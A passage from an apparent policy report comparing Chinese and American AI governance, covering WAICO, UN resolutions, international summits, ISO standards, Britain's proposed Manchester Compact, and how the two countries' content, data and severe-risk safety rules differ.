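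By 9 November, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was counting 38 founding members, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. Most of them were probably not yet bound by the treaty, since a country that signs one normally has to ratify it first. China's legislature ratified it only on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision, and Guo said that China was the first country to do so. He also said that China was still helping to set up the organisation and put it into operation.

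The treaty gives WAICO modest powers, at least in SESEC's summary. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and create working groups. The organisation has three priorities: building AI skills in developing countries, matching those who need AI with those who can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. SESEC mentions no power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or give orders to a company. WAICO will therefore be closer to a development and trade-promotion agency than to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. If WAICO does shape safety rules, it will probably do so through the working groups, but the Council has not yet announced any.

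Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents WAICO as the first body of its kind. That claim is defensible if "organization" means a body that states create by treaty. Governments had already formed the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and SESEC treats it as WAICO's counterpart among richer countries, but it does not rest on a treaty of its own.

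### Whom the principles serve

Sovereignty comes first in most Chinese texts on AI governance. In practice, this means each government decides what AI may do and generate on its territory, which protects Beijing's controls over political content from foreign objections. The principle also appeals to governments that have little in common with Beijing but are tired of conditions from Washington or Brussels.

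Most of the signatories joined WAICO for help with development. Xi told the Shanghai conference that WAICO answered "the call of the Global South", meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reports that China offered these countries 5,000 places on specialised AI courses. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the treaty's other aims. Signatories such as Laos and Lesotho have no large AI developers, so when WAICO matches supply with demand, Chinese companies will provide much of the supply.

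China also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and developing countries, many of which trade heavily with China, hold a large majority there. China has no seat in the G7 or the OECD, the groups of rich countries where much Western AI policy begins. Its support for the UN is slightly at odds with its founding of WAICO, a separate organisation in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres helped to ease this tension by attending the signing. He told the conference that every nation "needs a seat at the table" and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported.

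The principle against exclusive groups is the most directly useful to Beijing, because China cannot buy the best chips and so gains most from a rule against withholding them. In June 2026 the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" and against dividing AI into spheres of influence. Its commentary named investment restrictions, chip controls and limits on cloud computing as examples of what "some people" in the United States were doing (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The fact that the principle suits China doesn't make it wrong, and many countries that have no quarrel with Washington would also like fewer restrictions.

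### Is China exporting its standards too?

Chinese commentators noticed Bessent's remark about rolling out American values. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by Fudan researchers, interprets it as an ambition to compete over norms. It says this ambition could influence regulation as far away as the European Union. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, wrote more bluntly that Washington was using the talks to push through global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage, whereas China only wanted a fairer say.

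The second half of Chen's argument is hard to accept as it stands. SESEC points out that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities and compares the organisation's pattern to that of the Belt and Road. A health ministry without its own AI engineers will tend to adopt the methods of whoever trains its staff and supplies its software, even if nobody tells it to. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

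In their article criticising Bessent, the Fudan researchers describe Chinese technology spreading in much the same way that Washington hopes to spread American practices. They write that developers around the world increasingly choose Chinese open models because these perform well at little or no cost, and that Chinese technical frameworks, toolchains and cloud services may spread with the models.

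Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes China, Russia and India, agreed to strengthen coordination of "governance rules, and technical standards" for AI while respecting national sovereignty, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Poorer countries often adopt the agency's standards as national policy because they cannot afford to write their own. When Li Qiang first announced WAICO, Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a way to set standards on safety, ethics and interoperability for the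 Global South.

The criticism is fair about China's general direction but premature about WAICO, which has issued no standards. The American export programme also excludes Chinese suppliers and models from its packages, while the published accounts of WAICO mention no requirement that members give up American ones. China may have less need to exclude its rival, because a country that is behind in the best chips and models usually prefers an open market. It might become less open if it took the lead.

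### What a country with two offers gains and loses

Kenya's health ministry, which was considering an American package for reading chest X-rays, could also use WAICO, since Kenya is a founding member. The ministry might send engineers on one of the Chinese training courses and have them adapt a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, at little cost. Since the US Commerce Department favours proposals that compete with Chinese ones, a Chinese bid might even get the ministry better American terms.

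Having two suppliers would also cause problems. The ministry could not put the Chinese model inside the American package, so it might end up with one system in Nairobi and another in Mombasa, each with its own security rules and trained staff. If the Mombasa system began to miss tuberculosis in children, its supplier would have no particular reason to warn the other supplier. In a small ministry, the same two or three officials would probably have to attend both sets of meetings.

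WAICO's published priorities are access and training. Like the American programme, it does not offer an independent safety test. A country with a good technical university can do some of this testing itself, but Lesotho will more likely have to trust the seller, and having two sellers to choose from does little to change that.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments have repeatedly agreed on texts about AI despite their rivalry over suppliers. In 2024 each led a resolution through the UN General Assembly and co-sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted both by consensus.

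| | American-led resolution | Chinese-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | International cooperation on building AI capacity |
| What it asks of governments | Encourage testing for risks before and after AI systems go into use; respect human rights; narrow the digital divide | Help developing countries with skills, research and infrastructure; keep the business environment open and non-discriminatory |
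| Scope | Non-military AI | Non-military AI |
| Co-sponsors | More than 120 countries, including China | More than 140 countries, including the United States |

The American text is mainly about making AI trustworthy and the Chinese one about making it available. The two aims are compatible, so each government could accept the other's as an addition to its own. Agreement was also easier because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and both texts leave out military uses.

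Consensus was also easy because nobody was going to check compliance, so each government could interpret the words in its own way. Washington supported the Chinese resolution, which favours a non-discriminatory business environment, while forbidding the sale of the best American chips to China. Beijing supported the American resolution, which asks for respect for human rights in the use of AI, without changing how its police use facial recognition. The two resolutions are evidence that the countries can agree on a common text, but much weaker evidence that either would accept a rule that required it to change what it does.

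They also date from the Biden years. In March 2025 the Trump administration told the General Assembly that it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, which the American AI resolution was meant to advance. China can now cite that resolution more readily than the United States can.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, again without a vote, on the terms of two new bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and researchers can discuss that evidence. The United Nations scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in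 2027.

China supported both and had called for them in its July 2025 plan, but the United States turned against them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the United States objected strongly and that Guterres saw the panel as "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI".

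American officials argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and that authoritarian governments could use international bodies to spread their own model of a controlled society. The second worry has some basis, given the surveillance proposals at the telecommunications agency. But it is an odd objection to a panel that summarises research, has two American scientists among its members and cannot tell any government what to do. The administration was probably more concerned that a body that begins by describing risks might later recommend remedies.

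Chinese commentary on the bilateral dialogue suggested that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk. A UN panel with both American and Chinese scientists could still draft a neutral definition as a starting point, which neither government would have to present as a concession. But an American negotiator would find it awkward to cite a body that Washington voted against.

### From Paris to New Delhi

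The international AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China joined about sixty countries in a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain did not sign, as Tsinghua University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence International Governance noted in a headline. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government objected instead that the text was not practical enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

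A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China were together again among the more than eighty signatories of a declaration on the impact of AI. The declaration supports secure, trustworthy and robust AI and lists several voluntary projects, including ways to share tools and widen access to computing. Kratsios repeated at the same summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. Signing the declaration was consistent with that position because it created no authority and imposed no duty.

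China has signed more of these texts than the United States, but not all of them. It attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not join the ministers' statement there. In February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit, both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain. About 35 of the 85 countries attending supported it. The two countries' refusal ought to lower expectations for the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. Both countries seem to sign summit declarations when the texts concern civilian AI, promise wider access and let each government judge its own conduct.

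### How rivals agree on a technical standard

American and Chinese experts work together more regularly in the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018.

Suppose Chinese engineers want a common format for recording AI accidents. The Chinese standards body submits a proposal, and the committee takes it up if enough national members vote for it and several promise to supply experts. Those experts, perhaps from Huawei, Microsoft and a German testing company, write a draft in a working group. National bodies send comments, often hundreds, and the group has to answer each one. A revised draft goes to a formal vote and passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes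 are against. The process commonly takes about three years.

The United States and China have one vote each, so neither can pass or block a standard alone. Most of the persuading happens in the working groups, where delegates who bring test data and workable draft text have an advantage over those who make speeches about values. The US government worries that China will gain influence by sending more experts and organising friendly countries. WAICO could eventually help China do this, although many of its members would first have to join the committee and find people to send.

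The process has produced real agreement. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The organisation must name who is responsible, assess the effects on people, keep records and audit itself. China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

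Each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk under this standard, so two companies can both meet it and still disagree about whether a model is safe to release. The committee reached agreement partly by leaving those criteria out. The same method could produce a shared form for reporting accidents or a shared vocabulary, both of which the new incident channel needs. It would work much less well for a limit on how much help a model may give someone planning a cyberattack, because one country's choice of limit directly affects the other's security. A three-year process would also be too slow for such a limit.

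### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to try again for a global AI deal, this time through the G20, a smaller group that includes both the United States and China. Britain takes over its presidency for 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he warned that AI could become harder to control and said that self-improving AI, meaning AI that helps to build more capable AI, "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

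According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), Burnham's proposal, which he calls the Manchester Compact, would commit governments to keeping people able to intervene in what AI systems do, to reporting incidents and to independent safety checks. The G20 has agreed to something similar before. In June 2019, with Trump and Xi both in Osaka, its leaders endorsed AI principles taken from the OECD. China did not help write the OECD's text but accepted it once it came through a group China belonged to.

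Britain has some standing as a broker because it brought the United States and China together at Bletchley. But two weeks before Burnham's speech, it joined a US-led supply-chain coalition by signing the San Francisco Declaration, so Chinese diplomats may reasonably question its impartiality.

The clearest early response came from Burnham's Parliament, where there was already pressure for stronger oversight at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. Critics can fairly say that Britain is asking others to promise what it has not yet required of companies in London. The government would presumably answer that a British law would do little about models built in California or Hangzhou. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI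 risks?* (2026) raises the broader doubt about how much he can do.

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have endorsed the compact in its first few days, but their earlier statements suggest which parts would be hardest to agree on. Human control and incident reporting should be easier, since both governments have already spoken in favour of human control and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Independent checks would be much harder, because the United States has no federal law requiring them before release and has voted against a UN panel with far weaker powers. China would have to decide whether a foreign specialist could count as independent. Because the G20 works by consensus, either country could have the clause on independent checks removed, and Burnham would then have to choose between a weaker compact with both signatures and a stronger one without them.

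## How far do the two countries' safety standards and values differ?

Chinese and American standards conflict over political content. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 does what Chinese regulators want, but its refusal gives an American government buyer a reason to reject it. The two countries' rules on consumers and data also differ, though a company can usually obey both. Both governments name almost the same severe risks, such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control, and a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas would be unacceptable in either country. However, the official Chinese test hardly measures these risks, and the US government lets companies set their own limits.

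### Which documents count

China's binding rules start with the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt laboratories and companies that keep their models in-house. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities.

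The measures contain no test scores. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, followed them with more detailed technical requirements, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). These became the basis for a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but officials can use it when they test and register services, so a company that ignores it risks trouble when it files. Its American translators, at Georgetown University, are unsure whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

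TC260 also publishes a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare version 2.0 to NIST's voluntary risk framework, but expect China to turn its advice into binding standards much faster. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 was already recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard for grading risks.

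NIST added a Generative AI Profile to its framework in July 2024. CAISI has mostly published drafts. Its predecessor issued one in January 2025 on preventing misuse of powerful models, with appendices on cyberattack and on chemical and biological weapons. CAISI issued another in January 2026 on how to run and report automated tests. The mandatory federal text is a purchasing rule, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025.

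The two governments' firmest requirements differ. China sets numerical pass marks for content but offers only advice on weapons. The US government imposes conditions on political content when it is buying AI, and relies on companies to decide how dangerous a frontier model is allowed to be.

### What the Chinese test measures

The Chinese national standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The groups cover "socialist core values" (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial violations (five), the rights of other people (seven), and the accuracy and usefulness of answers in sensitive fields such as medicine (two). Providers write their own test questions, update them at least monthly, and draw random samples from them.

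| Test | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, covering the values and discrimination groups | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, on China and on personal characteristics | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

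The main question bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the values and discrimination groups, but only 20 for each risk in the other groups, such as invading someone's privacy or stealing a trade secret. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week.

A model can't pass by refusing to talk about politics. The questions it is expected to answer must cover China's political system, history, image and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the developer has to teach it how to answer acceptably as well as when to refuse.

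The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. An evaluator could count instructions for making a poison as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but the test does not measure the model's ability to help. The February 2024 version did tell providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or be used to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for these dangers.

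The 90 per cent pass mark shows that the standard's drafters had in mind harms that may be tolerable if they are infrequent. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. That may be acceptable for rude remarks about people from Henan, but even one working recipe for anthrax would concern a biosecurity specialist.

NIST's Generative AI Profile lists twelve risks, most of which have a rough Chinese counterpart, including bias, privacy, intellectual property, obscene or violent content, and confident false statements. The profile also covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it has no entry for subversion or for harming the national image.

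### Political content

Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party has promoted an official list of twelve such values since 2012, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. In the AI rules the phrase mainly introduces a list of forbidden content. Regulators almost anywhere would object to some of this content, such as ethnic hatred and the promotion of terrorism. The list also covers inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the nation's image. The ban on harming the nation's image can cover true statements, such as an accurate death toll for the famine of 1959 to 1961.

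Trump's order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not apply to chatbots sold to the public, which it says the government should hesitate to regulate. A law dictating the political content of private chatbots would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

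The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms. Agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may ask for more, including details of the vendor's bias tests, the filters on the model's output, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract.

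The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, has been drafting its own clause. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft called for contractors to make commercial efforts to comply with the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure compliance.

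The American requirement of neutrality is itself political. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and counts the concept of unconscious bias as part of it. A model that summarised the psychological research on unconscious bias might follow the order's rule on scientific inquiry but break its rule on ideology. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with President Biden's, which treated discrimination by AI as a harm to prevent. When the Office of Management and Budget restated the principles, it dropped the words "such as DEI", which the order attaches to "ideological dogmas". The shorter wording is more even-handed, but its authority still comes from the order.

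Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports Trump's remark at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, "and neither do other countries". China, however, has Marxism in its constitution.

The two sets of rules still differ in scope and in the effect of disclosure. An American vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions that shape its model's opinions, and can sell an openly partisan chatbot to anyone except the government. China's rule covers what the general public may read, and disclosure does not make forbidden content lawful.

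### Do the rules show in the models?

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models and repeated the exercise 100 times. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and less accurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A model might give such an answer because its developer trained it to mislead people about Liu, or it might make one up because censors had removed most mentions of him from the Chinese web pages it learned from.

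Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. In January 2025 the American testing company Promptfoo gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and reported that the model refused about 85 per cent of them. Promptfoo had chosen prompts likely to provoke refusals, so its figure doesn't mean that R1 would refuse most ordinary questions about China.

Research on American models has concentrated on political slant. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. They saw less slant when the researchers had told the models to be neutral. The study measures perceived slant, which matters to a government worried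 about public trust, but readers can perceive slant in an accurate answer.

A test with paired prompts avoids some of this difficulty. The tester asks a model for the same thing from opposite political positions, such as an essay defending each party's health policy, and compares how fully it answers each request. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 per cent. An Anthropic model graded the answers, so rival companies might reasonably want a different grader. The Office of Management and Budget mentions paired prompts as one method a vendor could use.

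Developers have since replaced all these models. The studies support the conclusion that Chinese models withheld facts about Chinese politics far more often than American ones did, as one would expect from the Chinese rules. They don't show which country's models are more political, because a Chinese refusal rate and an American slant score measure different things. No comparable evidence yet shows how much Trump's order has changed American models.

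### Consumer and data rules

Most of the differences here are the kind multinational companies deal with every day. The Chinese standard requires providers to get consent before training on personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information such as medical records. Users must be able to opt out of training on their conversations, and the standard suggests that the setting should take no more than four clicks to reach. Services suitable for children must let guardians limit how much time children spend on them.

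The United States has no general federal privacy law, but it has a law protecting children's data online and a growing number of state privacy laws. A company could adopt the stricter rule on each point, since no American law prevents it from, for example, putting its privacy switch within four clicks.

The two countries also mostly agree that a model should not discriminate by race, sex or religion. They may disagree about developers' attempts to correct for bias. In his order, Trump criticizes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a vendor with such a feature could lose a federal contract. The Chinese standard requires developers to work on accuracy and forbids discriminatory content, but it doesn't treat diversity as a hostile ideology.

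Reporting duties are harder to combine. A provider in China that discovers illegal use must keep records and report it to the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors when they ask. An American agency would not want its employees' conversations in those records, so a company serving both would need separate servers and accounts for its Chinese users. This is expensive, but the engineering and legal solutions are known.

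### Severe risks

Official Chinese advice now covers more of the dangers that American developers test for. Sheehan and Singer found that Framework 2.0 warned in some detail that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warned that criminals could build malicious models from open-weight ones, and recommended "circuit breakers" for extreme situations in which people might lose control of a system.

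In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 says that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, and that models have begun to show signs of improving themselves. It asks whether AI could develop faster than people can predict or control. One of the framework's five governing principles now includes preventing loss of control, and a new appendix covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The framework also makes promoting innovation the first priority. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents it as an update that keeps the existing structure of classifying risks, responding with technical measures and adding wider governance.

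American companies worry about much the same things. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI that could speed up AI research. The research group METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. One is South Korean, one Emirati and one Canadian, and none is Chinese. Chinese companies do have a set of industry safety commitments, and the organisers added the prevention of frontier risks to it in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

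| Danger | Chinese advice | Practice of leading American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Keep sensitive material out of the training data | Measure how much the model could help an attacker; add protections above a threshold |
| Cyberattack | Watch for attacks that AI makes faster, larger and more automated | Test whether the model can find and exploit software flaws |
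| Loss of control | Keep final decisions with people; install circuit breakers | Test for signs that the model could evade supervision or pursue aims of its own |

The two countries differ more in their methods than in the dangers they address. Removing dangerous material from the training data is sensible, but a model with a search tool can look some of it up, a problem that China's Framework 2.0 mentions. American-style testing would catch this if the testers gave the model the same tool, although the companies still set their own risk thresholds.

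The two countries would also grade the same model differently. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the Chinese framework has five levels, from low to extremely serious risk, based on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Google DeepMind sets its "critical capability levels" by the abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. If the same powerful model were used in a video game and in a power station's control room, the Chinese method would probably give the power station a higher grade, while the American one would give both the same result because the model's abilities are the same. To agree on a common definition of a "major risk", officials will have to decide whether to grade the model or its use.

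Scientists have found it easier to agree than governments have. In April 2026 the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other Western researchers in London. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), their joint statement warned that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. The last text on such dangers that both governments agreed to, the Bletchley Declaration, is more general. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes it as saying that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

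The two countries' standards therefore overlap, but unevenly. Sheehan and Singer judge that concern about political content has driven China's binding AI rules and will probably remain the main priority. They also found in 2025 that China's system for testing frontier risks lagged behind the American one. Chinese developers are only advised to test for biosecurity risks, but they may be unable to open a service to the public if they neglect the content test.

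### One model, two sets of rules

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to offer a chatbot to the public in Shanghai and sell the same chatbot to the US Department of Energy. It would have to meet both the Chinese standard and the US federal neutrality rules, which the department's *Acquisition Letter* (2026) put into practice in May.

| Requirement | Can one version satisfy both countries? |
|---|---|
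| Refuse instructions for making a nerve agent | Yes |
| Answer physics questions accurately | Yes |
| Let users switch off training on their conversations | Yes |
| Report illegal use to the Chinese authorities | Only if the company separates Chinese users and their records |
| Answer factual questions about 1989 truthfully | No |
| Tell an American agency about changes made for foreign regulators | Yes, but the answer may cost it the contract |

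The company might hope to rely on the Chinese test's tolerance for some failed answers. Suppose its question banks are as small as the standard permits, and its model candidly answers every question on subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. These three risks account for 150 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank. If an evaluator failed all 150 answers but passed every other one, the model would score 92.5 per cent and pass.

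The model would fail the refusal test. The same three risks account for at least 60 of the 500 questions that it should refuse. If it answered all 60, it would refuse at most 88 per cent, short of the required 95. Passing would not by itself make the model compliant, because the 2023 measures forbid any amount of this content.

Disclosure would not help the company much in Washington. Telling the Department of Energy that it had trained the model to uphold socialist values might go some way towards satisfying the neutrality principle, but the order offers disclosure as a way to comply with that principle only. A model that would not describe what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 would still have trouble meeting the truth-seeking principle.

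The obvious answer is to make two versions. Training a separate Chinese version would be safer for the company than keeping one model and putting a political filter over the Chinese service. The filter would be cheaper, but the standard applies its 90 per cent test to what the model produces before any further processing. Training a separate version complicates the severe-risk tests, because additional training can change abilities and refusals unrelated to its purpose. A good result for the Singapore original would be useful evidence about the Shanghai version, but a careful tester would repeat the weapons and cyberattack tests on the Shanghai version.

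This example assumes that neither government objects to the company's nationality, but that assumption may be wrong. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of its contract clause, defines "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States, which suggests that a model's origin could matter as well as its answers.

### What gets lost in translation

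The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 was issued with an English title that begins "Basic security requirements". The Georgetown translators changed "security" to "safety" because they thought the text dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. Both words are fair translations of *anquan*, but neither would lead an English-speaking reader to expect the standard's rule against harming the national image.

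Other translated terms can mislead too. In the standard's phrase "illegal and unhealthy information", "unhealthy" translates *buliang*, which means bad or undesirable and lets officials object to some content that is not illegal. The word translated as "foreign" literally means outside the borders of mainland China, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. An American lawyer who read only the English might misunderstand which training data the rule on foreign sources affects.

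The incident channel could suffer from the same problem. If a chatbot in Guangzhou began producing thousands of messages in favour of Taiwanese independence, a Chinese official could honestly call it an AI *anquan* incident. An American official who had agreed to warnings about AI safety incidents would have in mind something like a model breaking into a bank. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that in May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University included talks on terminology among the narrow forms of cooperation she thought realistic. Such talks could produce a list of agreed examples, which would help the channel more than another joint sentence about safety.

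The term "human control" translates well enough, and both countries' presidents have used the idea. Sheehan and Singer point out that, for the Communist Party, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. An American official might want a human in charge partly to prevent the state from using AI against its citizens. Chinese and American officials could both support a shutdown switch while disagreeing about who should have access to it.

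### Do values rule out a shared standard?

Values enter every standard, which some people take to mean that rivals with different values can't share any. Someone decided, for instance, that the Chinese test needed 50 questions about separatism and only 20 about privacy. A test for biological weapons also requires judgments about how much help is too much and how many innocent student questions a model may refuse in order to stop one criminal. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing methods but has said China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone, AI Safety in China reported.

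The conclusion doesn't follow, because people with different values often want the same thing. A Chinese party official may fear a smallpox attack as a threat to social stability and an American official may fear it as a threat to individual lives, but both would want the model to refuse to help with it. The argument would also rule out common international standards for aircraft safety, which involve judgments about acceptable risk and the value of human life, yet the United States and China both follow such standards. Cai objects to one country writing the framework, and that objection doesn't apply to a framework written by both.

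The rival argument is that governments can separate tests for severe risks from political ones. American policy already does this to some extent. The Office of Management and Budget's neutrality memo excludes the methods and standards that agencies develop for measuring AI in general use, so a CAISI test of whether a model can help grow a dangerous virus doesn't have to cover diversity policy. In China, the main political test is in the national standard and the advice on weapons is in the governance framework, so in principle officials could discuss weapons without reopening the political test.

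Safety tests are easier to separate from political values when they describe a physical or technical act than when their definitions depend on who is acting and why. Whether a model can help someone culture anthrax or shut down a hospital's computers does not depend on political views. But the Chinese list places terrorism and extremism beside separatism, and the two governments disagree on who is a terrorist. In 2020 Washington removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, while Beijing still treats it as a terrorist organisation. They also disagree about software for getting past China's internet filters, which Beijing restricts and the US government has helped fund. A shared cyberattack test would have to exclude such software to avoid a dispute about censorship.

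Technical safety questions are easier to separate from political ones than the institutions that handle them. China's TC260 is responsible for both the content standard and the advice on weapons. The US body, CAISI, tests for dangerous abilities but has also measured how often Chinese models repeat state narratives. If an engineer from either body brought a purely technical test to a meeting, the other side could still be suspicious of how the engineer's office would use the results.

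On balance, the case for separation is stronger, at least for weapons and for attacks on computer networks. Separation is easier for measurements than for limits. Suppose both countries used the same 200 laboratory problems to measure how much a model could help with a dangerous virus, but China restricted models that solved at least 60 and the United States restricted those that solved at least 90. Officials would be discussing the same number, but an open-weight model that solved 75 could still be released in California and downloaded in Shanghai, despite China's limit.

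## Does each side trust the other's safety tests?

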